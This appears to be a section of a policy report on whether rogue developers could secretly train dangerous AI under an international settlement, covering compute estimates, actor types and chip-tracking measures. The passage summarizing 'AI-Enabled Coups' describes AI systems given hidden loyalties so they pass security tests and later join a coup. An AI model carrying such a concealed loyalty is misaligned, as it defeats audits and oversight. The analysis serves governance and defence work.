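In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which in her forecast would raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. One of her six hypotheses, the "lifetime anchor", compares training to a person growing up. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

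That number is very close to the amount of computation a small actor can perform. The sixteen-chip cluster would perform 10^24 FLOP in five years at 40% of its rated speed. However, Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain implies that a lifetime of brain computation is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, which would take the cluster between 18 days and 500 years.

Cotra did not expect machines to learn as efficiently as people. If the lifetime anchor is right, she put the median requirement at about a thousand times the human figure, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude. GPT-3 trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays a computer game, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Evolution may also give babies a good deal of useful structure at birth, such as a sense of what faces look like.

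She was still sceptical of the anchor after this adjustment, because it implied a substantial chance that someone could have built transformative AI with less compute than AlphaStar used in 2019, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could have afforded that, yet none had succeeded. She gave more weight to hypotheses based on how much more data neural networks need as they get larger, which have medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. She estimated that repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP.

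Her forecast also sets a floor on the compute required. Under the lifetime anchor, it assumes that the requirement halves every three and a half years but can fall only about a hundredfold from its 2020 level, from a median of about 10^28 FLOP to 10^26 by 2100. A sixteen-chip cluster would need 500 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so with this floor the smallest actors never reach transformative AI. But the floor was a guess, and the assumed decline of about 1.2x a year is much slower than in most later measurements.

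The brain is also a poor guide to the minimum computation required. It shows that a certain amount is enough, given the right algorithm, but Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The vast evolutionary search that produced the brain offers little protection either, because a developer who obtains a finished algorithm does not have to repeat it. The human genome fits in about 750 megabytes, so whatever a newborn inherits through its genes takes up little space.

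Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AGI might work like a brain, argues that the hardware requirement could be lower still. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He takes the brain's computation as an upper bound and lowers Carlsmith's count of neural signals to at most 10^14 a second, which is about the speed of the computer's graphics card. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

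Several readers with hardware experience disagreed. One argued that graphics cards reach their top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's connections are sparse and irregular. This reader expected moving the data to be the bottleneck and thought the job would need about a hundred cards. A computer engineer who works on AI chips calculated that 17 H100s could handle the arithmetic, but that the connections would fill 68 terabytes of memory. He estimated that a suitable system would need 960 data-centre chips and cost perhaps $50 million.

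Byrnes replied that a programmer would not have to copy the brain neuron by neuron, because a hundred neurons might together perform one function that a computer could carry out in a few steps. The argument cannot be settled until somebody knows the algorithm. Byrnes's estimate assumes that people already know how to build the AGI and have spent a few years making it more efficient.

If such an algorithm also learned as efficiently as a person, a lifetime of learning at 10^14 FLOP per second would take 10^23 FLOP, or about six months on the sixteen-chip cluster. No published method comes close to that efficiency, but because one might be found, a settlement would be unwise to assume that a minimum compute requirement will protect it. A small actor's main obstacle may be discovering the algorithm, in which case the danger would arrive suddenly, when someone published it or let it leak.

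### Cheaper training also helps the largest developers

Large actors benefit from cheaper training as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the level that a given budget, large or small, can reach.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who each spend a constant amount on training. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the company can do the same, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large investor has a more powerful model. Heim and Pilz call the interval before a dangerous capability spreads the "critical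 period", in which governments can prepare defences or restrict access to chips.

The crossing-time formula gives the length of this period. If the large investor can use L FLOP on a run, the small actor can reach the same capability ln(L/B)/ln(g) years later. This gap doesn't depend on R, so nobody needs to know in advance how much compute a dangerous capability requires. An authority that trained at 10^27 FLOP would encounter each new capability 7.1 years before the sixteen-chip cluster could reach it if g is 3, and 3.4 years before if g is 10.

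A settlement that bound everyone would provide less warning. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, lawful developers could use only two and a half times as much compute as the hidden cluster, which at 3x a year would put them ten months ahead. They also might not be looking for dangerous capabilities.

The real interval could be longer or shorter than the formula suggests. Pilz and colleagues note that large companies have increased their training spending much faster than anyone else, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, which lengthens the interval. Companies have also become more secretive, so outsiders may learn of improvements late. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The interval falls to zero, however, if a developer releases a model's weights or a thief steals them.

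The large investor's advantage can also shrink when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best-funded laboratory has little left to gain and everyone else can catch up. If some dangerous task had a similar ceiling, a small actor could eventually do it as well as the authority. The authority would still have more chips and could run more copies of its AI, but whether that would protect anyone depends on the kind of attack.

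In a later version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) warn that both oversight of large clusters and defensive use of AI may be inadequate if a model lets individuals do great harm or if nobody can control it. Governments might then need moratoria on particular areas of research. The formula shows why they might be tempted to impose them. If the compute requirement falls 3x a year, halving the number of chips a rogue developer can hide delays the crossing by less than eight months. In the example with 10^27 FLOP, slowing the fall to 1.5x a year delays the crossing by twelve years.

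## Which actors could attempt it: a small lab, a wealthy individual or a faction?

The crossing-time formula describes a rogue developer only by the training compute it can obtain. A real developer also needs money, people who know how to manage a large training run, and a way to keep the project secret for months or years. A small laboratory has the people but few chips. A wealthy individual can pay for staff and chips but has to acquire them without attracting notice. A faction, meaning a group inside a government, a company or the enforcement body itself, may already control chips and staff that the settlement has approved.

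| Actor | Money | Chips | Skilled people | Secrecy | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | Millions of dollars | Tens, perhaps hundreds | Already on staff | Poor, since inspectors know the researchers | Belief in the technology, profit |
| Wealthy individual | Up to billions | Must buy them | Must hire them | Purchases and hiring leave records | Ambition, ideology |
| Faction | Its institution's budget | Authorised clusters | Colleagues with clearance | Official cover, but colleagues may report it | Power, fear of a rival |

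### What a run costs

The MIRI draft's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, and a training run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars. That fits *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

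Models close to the frontier can be much cheaper. In its technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. That figure is based on about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. DeepSeek acknowledges that it leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

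The assumption that chips can be rented matters most for a rogue developer, because renting would mean running a forbidden project on somebody else's premises. The purchase price is therefore a better guide to what a breakout would cost. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months. Buying that many would cost about $64 million at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's figure for sixteen H100s. The building, network and power supply would be extra. The 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a frontier cluster would cost between $300 million and $3 billion.

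These costs fall as methods and hardware improve. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which would take a billion-dollar run down to a million dollars. That is about 4x a year, close to the combined rate for algorithms and hardware in the crossing-time formula. Costs would probably fall more slowly for an isolated developer.

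### A small laboratory has talent but little hardware

A small team of experienced researchers would know which published methods work and how to rescue a failing run, but it would lack the chips to test its own ideas at scale. Several laboratories could pool their permitted clusters, and Barnett expects methods for training across separate sites to keep improving. But sixty laboratories with sixteen chips each would have fewer than a thousand in total, and every partner would bring in more people who might reveal the project.

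Leading AI researchers are easy to watch. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so even a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. A laboratory that already employs such people doesn't have to recruit them, but inspectors under a settlement would probably know their names. If they stopped publishing and turned down other jobs, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

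Their motive could be ordinary. The people who lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, as Barnett points out, and they expect to gain personally from building it. Researchers who thought a settlement exaggerated the danger might break its rules without wanting to hurt anybody. Such people probably far outnumber those who want a catastrophe.

### A wealthy individual has to buy everything

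Thousands of people are rich enough to spend $64 million on chips, and hundreds could spend $3 billion. However, each purchase leaves records with the seller and the bank, and the building that houses the chips has an unusual electricity bill. Smuggled chips leave fewer records, but the smugglers can inform on the buyer. The buyer also has to recruit from the same small group of researchers, without the official cover that a government could offer them.

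No one is known to have spent a private fortune on a forbidden AI system. The closest documented parallel is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that tried to build weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), it had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, and it recruited scientists in Japan, Russia and elsewhere. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should start it.

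The group's biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed key members, including some on death row. To make botulinum toxin, members gathered soil where the bacterium lives, then brewed an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid in home-made fermenters. The liquid had no effect on mice. One member reportedly slipped into a tank and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. In 1990 the group sprayed the liquid from trucks anyway, near the parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases. In 1993 it made 10 to 20 tons of anthrax slurry, apparently from a strain used in vaccines.

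Aum Shinrikyo had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. It killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and twelve on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted 5,500 injured in Tokyo, though other counts are lower. Chemical weapons experts told the subcommittee's staff that a better batch and a better way of spreading it could easily have killed tens of thousands.

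Money did not buy the group the skills it lacked. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The group tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers.

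Secrecy also made the work harder. Members avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because the police could have traced the order, so they probably never had a dangerous strain. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group took the arrests to mean that a raid was imminent and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. It did not seriously resume work on biological weapons until 1992.

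The authorities missed stronger clues than that. When anthrax slurry fell on a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, residents complained of the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In July 1994, police came to the group's compound after a strange odour spread from it, but the group refused them entry and they did not pursue the matter. The authorities acted in force only after the subway attack, with more than 500 raids in under six months.

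Bleek attributes Aum's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that a later group may be more competent. He also cautions against generalising from one very odd case. The parallel with AI is weakest where Aum had the most trouble. A rogue developer can download a capable open model and the code to train it further, whereas Aum could not download a lethal strain. A developer can also measure progress throughout a run, although benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. But running a large cluster also takes practical skill, and a settlement would have inspectors looking for chips from the start.

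### A faction can work from the inside

Aum had also placed members inside the Japanese government, including its police and military, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A faction that formed within a settlement's own institutions would start with far more insiders.

At an authorised site with 100,000 H100s, a faction that diverted 1% of the chips for two years, or all of them for a week, could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed. The sixteen-chip cluster would need more than a century to do as much. The faction would have to pass the work off as an approved project, which is hard if rival states inspect the site and much easier if the faction controls the inspectors.

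A group with access to the authority's own system might not need a large training run, because they could retrain that system to obey them. This would also be a breakout if the settlement forbade the resulting system.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and many others to stay out of the way. Any of these people can refuse, which is one of the main protections against a coup. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, the plotters would no longer need their consent.

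The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The leader of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty, so that military robots, for example, would pass security tests and later join a coup. Senior officials could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

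Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to oversee the leading projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier, so that a loyalty hidden by one supplier would not affect every system.

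Sharing advanced AI conflicts with the purpose of a settlement that reserves it to one authority, and each additional holder of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. The authority could reduce this conflict by keeping the weights in one place while letting courts, legislatures or member states use the system under supervision and read its logs. Audits also have limits, because someone who hides a loyalty in the system may know exactly which tests the auditors will run.

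The argument is least convincing where physical force decides the outcome. As long as people carry most of the weapons, a faction needs many of them to cooperate or stand aside. The argument becomes stronger as armies and police forces automate, though a government can choose to automate them slowly.

### What a host state could offer

All three actors would find the work easier in a country that never joined the settlement. A small laboratory could move there and work openly, a wealthy individual could build a data centre without the sixteen-chip limit, and a faction could send its forbidden research there. MIRI worries about each of these routes in its analysis of countries outside its proposed agreement. It expects even a few emigrating researchers to make a disproportionate difference, because so few people can do the work, and it warns that member governments might secretly move projects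 to unmonitored places. Countries that pose no threat would still need monitoring, and small states might delay joining to avoid sharing the expense.

The main defence in MIRI's plan is to deny chips to non-members. The supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all leading AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines required, and three firms dominate the specialised memory. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce the best chips. The chips that country already had would gradually wear out.

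Other rules would apply to citizens of member states wherever they were. They could not fund, teach, equip or publish banned research, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes discouraging researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and paying for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive to poach. Before leaving the agreement, members would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise their large clusters.

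MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as historical examples. North Korea is an awkward example because sanctions made its programme costly but didn't stop it from building nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence might need to be built only once.

MIRI concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could cancel out its advantage in chips, but says, without giving a calculation, that this "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". The crossing-time formula gives an estimate for a host with 1,000 H100s, which could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. If a dangerous system would take 10^27 FLOP today, the host would have to wait 9.1 years before starting the run if the requirement fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, 5.3 years at a factor of 2, 3.4 years at 3, and 1.6 years at 10.

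"Many years" is therefore fair if the host is cut off from outside research and from stronger models, since its rate would probably be 2x or less. It is too optimistic if researchers elsewhere keep publishing or if the host attracts some of the best of them. The claim also depends on the state having few chips. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile hardware before it takes effect, and a state with about 40,000 H100s could start the run immediately.

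### How AI labour changes the staffing limit

A wealthy individual would gain a great deal from AI systems that could do most of the engineering. Hiring is one of the most visible parts of a secret project, and every employee is a possible informant. With a capable model on private hardware, the same project might need only a handful of people, or just its owner. AI could replace people more fully here than it could have for Aum, whose members still had to handle bacteria themselves, because training a model is computer work apart from obtaining and maintaining the hardware.

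A developer with sixteen chips would have to divide them between running AI researchers and testing those researchers' ideas. A small laboratory would face the same limit. It already has skilled people, so AI labour would speed up its work but not solve its shortage of hardware. A host state with little compute would still have more chips for both uses, though far fewer than the coalition it was trying to catch.

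Neither limit would constrain a faction much. It could run many copies of an AI researcher on authorised chips, and it would need fewer colleagues who might refuse to help or might report the project. Whistleblower protections, such as the asylum MIRI proposes for people who expose violations, would do little if no outsider knew of the work. The computers' activity logs could still expose the faction if someone outside it controlled the logs. Several rival institutions would need their own access to the logs, because a single overseer might belong to the faction.

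## Can chip tracking account for the world's AI hardware?

A faction can use chips that its own institution controls. A small laboratory or a wealthy individual needs hidden capacity, meaning chips that the settlement's monitors have not located. Monitors can search for the buildings that house such chips or track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking the chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training will let many small sites do the work of a large one, but AI chips all come from the same narrow supply chain. Monitors would locate each chip once, at the factory or in an initial count, and then check that it stayed under watch.

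Barnett thinks tracking newly made chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold and distributed.

### New chips

New chips are easy to track because their production depends on a few companies, the same ones MIRI's plan relies on to keep chips from non-members. TSMC's factories use ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns of each processor on a silicon wafer. The processor then goes to a packaging plant, where workers join it to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast enough to keep an AI chip supplied with data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

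Koopmanschap and Barten propose a registry that starts at the factory. Inspectors would follow each chip through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. The settlement would ban nearly all transfers to outsiders, and any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be sufficient with today's technology. If tracking failed, governments could halt all chip production, because they would only have to close a handful of plants.

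That judgement covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. It also does not address how the United States and China would check each other's work. Many of the most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so even deciding who may inspect them would be delicate.

In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also propose registering data centres, chip factories and manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of each. Random checks work well against large violations. If inspectors test a fraction p of all devices and n of them are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips.

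The same test has only a 1.6% chance of catching a violation as small as sixteen missing chips. For an even chance, inspectors would need to check about 850,000 chips from a register of 20 million. They could reduce the work by counting whole data centres at a time and leaving cameras behind, but they would still need to check chips in transit or in small offices individually.

### Chips already sold

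Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them, and it attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

An untraced chip has no owner listed in the public record, but it is not necessarily hidden. A cloud company that never announces its purchases may operate openly, and the manufacturer may have its name on an invoice. A government that could demand sales records would quickly identify many of these owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

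Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large facilities. A company may spread its chips over many sites and rent them to customers in other countries. A settlement would therefore have to find out where each owner keeps its chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest accounting for AI chips with a census based on chipmakers' records and government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre chips and already keep records for export control. Perfect coverage would be much harder, because a government could order companies to falsify their records. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let inspectors count chips at military sites.

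Even a very good census could miss enough chips to supply a small actor. If it located 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, it would miss about 20,000. Assuming each is as fast as an H100, that is enough for more than 1,200 clusters of the size the MIRI draft leaves uninspected. However, the missing chips might all be in one government bunker, in which case no small actor would benefit.

### What smuggling reveals

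The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tested these restrictions for several years. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Mulligan (May 2025) put the leakage at tens of thousands of chips a year. Estimates have since risen sharply. Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips reached China by disguised routes in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz (November 2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*.

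That is more than the 1.12 million chips that the ownership count attributes to China, but the two estimates may cover different chips and dates, so subtracting one from the other would be unreliable. Nvidia disputes the general picture. It told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But Nvidia was describing only known diversion, while Epoch was estimating the total.

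Prosecutors have pursued only some of this trade. In Singapore they charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, but the real number was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts. US authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

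Published model weights can also provide evidence of which chips were used in training. Fernholz reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the weights of leading Chinese models and found traces of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The developers might have used those chips legally in a data centre abroad, so the traces do not prove smuggling. A rogue developer would also be unlikely to publish its weights.

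Current smuggling into China is a pessimistic guide to smuggling under a settlement that includes China, because today's buyers are large companies evading American law. Under a joint settlement, a buyer would also have to hide the chips from its own government. But a network that can deliver tens of thousands of chips could supply sixteen to a private customer, and the loss would hardly show in any statistics.

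### Checking where a chip is

Location verification lets a chip report its position without a visit from an inspector. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

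d ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Cables and network equipment slow the signal, so the chip is usually much closer than that. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. Satellite navigation would be less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside a data centre.

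The method depends on keeping each chip's private key secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by having another machine near the server answer in the chip's place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-resistant hardware, but supports them as a cheap deterrent. It argues that a smuggler equipping a large data centre would have to fake thousands of locations. This deterrent is weaker against a rogue developer with sixteen chips, who would have to fake only sixteen locations.

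Timed signals are also better at detecting chips smuggled between countries than chips moved within a city. They can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Shanghai. But even a reply within one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the signal's source, so a chip moved from a university to a private basement in the same city could still pass. And if a chip stops replying, monitors cannot tell from that alone whether somebody has stolen it, unplugged it or thrown it away.

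Parts of this technology are already in use. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the company's operations, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory tracking, says that working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's worldwide total. Nvidia made the software compulsory on 30 November 2026 for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs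 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

In early December 2026, US law still did not require AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on that year's bill.

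The requirement could turn out to be weak, because a company might satisfy it with paperwork. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the draft accepts facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Given the existing products, the industry's doubts are hard to believe for a basic check, but more reasonable for one that must withstand a determined thief.

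The act also applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover a wealthy American who bought chips at home. A settlement would need to cover buyers everywhere.

### Chips that need permission to run

A location check shows that a chip has moved but doesn't stop it from working. Under an operating licence, the chip would run only while it held a valid digital permit, which would expire after a set time or amount of computation. If the chip went missing, the issuing authority could refuse to renew the permit, and the chip would stop working when the permit expired, even if nobody had found it.

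*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares several ways to build this. Engineers could scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable essential circuits when the licence ran out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, and a thief would have to defeat many of them. Another option is a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would check everything going in and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who broke it would defeat the whole system. The cheapest approach would adapt the counters that already record activity on H100s. Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, so they offer little protection against a hostile owner.

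Nobody has demonstrated a working licence system that would be secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Retrofitting would help with chips in known data centres but not with hidden ones, since their owners would not bring them in.

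Nvidia opposes any remote shut-off. In August 2025 it argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way into the chip, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A licence system need not be secret, and outside experts could test a published design. A single point of attack is still a concern, because anyone who stole the signing keys could license every hidden chip, and whoever controlled the authority could switch off the chips that a rival's hospitals and banks rely on.

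Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for a chip, which would lock down if the two disagreed. This would make it hard for either bloc to hide a backdoor, but it would also let each bloc stop the other's chips. Under a settlement imposed by one dominant power, other countries would lack this protection and have good reason to keep a reserve of unlicensed chips.

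| Measure | What exists | What is only proposed | US law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry from the factory onward | Companies' sales and export records | International register with inspections of factories, equipment and sites | Export licences and record-keeping for controlled chips |
| Location verification | Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 chips, and prototypes on H100s | Tamper-resistant checks on all advanced chips | No requirement, though the Chip Security Act is in the pending defence bill |
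| Operating licences | Activity counters that designers could adapt | Chips that stop when a licence lapses | No requirement, though Foster plans to propose one in 2027 |

### Would old chips wear out?

If a settlement lasted for decades, hidden chips might eventually fail. Nobody has seen how modern AI chips age over thirty years, because they have existed for only about a decade. Some last a long time; people still buy V100s, the chips Puri used, nine years after their launch.

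The number of chips an owner would have to hide depends heavily on how quickly they fail. If 10% of a hoard failed each year, about 12% would still work after twenty years, so an owner who wanted sixteen working chips at the end would have to start with about 130. At 20% a year, the owner would need about 1,400. These rates are only illustrative, and unused chips might last longer than chips that run all day.

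Falling compute requirements can easily cancel this advantage. If each year the compute needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor g and a fraction f of the chips fail, the hoard comes closer to being sufficient whenever g × (1 − f) is greater than 1. With 10% of chips failing each year, the hoard moves further from being sufficient only if g is below about 1.11. With 20% failing, the limit is 1.25. Even an isolated developer might improve its methods faster than that, so wear alone would protect a settlement only if research had almost stopped.

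Owners could also remove working chips from the registry by falsely reporting that they had failed. If 10% of 20 million registered chips broke every year, owners would report two million failures. If one in a thousand of those reports were false, 2,000 working chips could disappear annually. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule would have to cover chips that owners retire because better ones are available, so universities and small companies would lose their supply of cheap second-hand hardware. That is a modest drawback compared with those of most alternatives, and a settlement could introduce the rule immediately.

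### Would more countries learn to make chips?

The registry works because so few chip factories exist. More factories inside the settlement would require more inspections but would not create a gap in the registry. A factory in a country that refused inspectors would be a serious problem, because its chips would never be registered.

Governments can slow this down by controlling manufacturing equipment, especially ASML's machines. The Match Act, part of the same US defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would press American allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking tools to China. Dylan Patel, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, supports the act in Schneider, Patel and Nanos's *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?* and considers it far more important than a bill against renting chips remotely. The cost falls partly on the sellers, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according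 to Eastland. Denying a country machines also gives it a reason to build its own, and a settlement would have to keep denying them for as long as the bottleneck was needed.

The bottleneck is also less useful if older chips are good enough. TSMC made the V100 without EUV machines, and about 130 of them match the rated speed of sixteen H100s. As the compute requirement falls, a country or company could do more with chips from factories that are simpler to build. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret factories would eventually become feasible for this reason. They argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the small cluster it supplied, so monitors would lose the ability to detect clusters first. But an undetected factory could supply many clusters and replace their chips as they failed.

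Ansari notes that the tools for long-term control may arrive late. By Ansari's estimate, licensing hardware could take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, and production may become less concentrated over a similar period. Until licences were ready, a settlement would depend on human inspectors at the factories.

A new manufacturing method could remove the need for a large factory. Barnett considers this speculative and unlikely soon, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. That is reassuring for a ten-year treaty but much less so for a fifty-year one, particularly if AI systems can do the engineering. A settlement could ban such research, but cheaper chip production would be valuable for many peaceful purposes, and the ban would be hard to justify to countries without a chip industry.

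### Ordinary computers that become powerful enough

Most tracking proposals exempt consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude it from their analysis, so their conclusion that tracking still works when the compute threshold falls applies only to specialised AI chips. Aarne and Petrie think an exemption is workable, even though Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips. They argue that a large buyer would attract attention, that intelligence agencies and inspectors would notice heavy use by a state or a major company, and that there are too few cards for a very large stockpile.

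These arguments are weaker for small actors. The graphics card in Byrnes's January 2023 example of a high-end gaming computer performs about 10^14 operations a second, roughly a tenth of an H100's rated speed. By that measure, about 160 such cards would match the sixteen-chip limit. Someone could buy that many from shops and second-hand sellers without attracting attention, though the cards would have slower connections between them and be less efficient for training.

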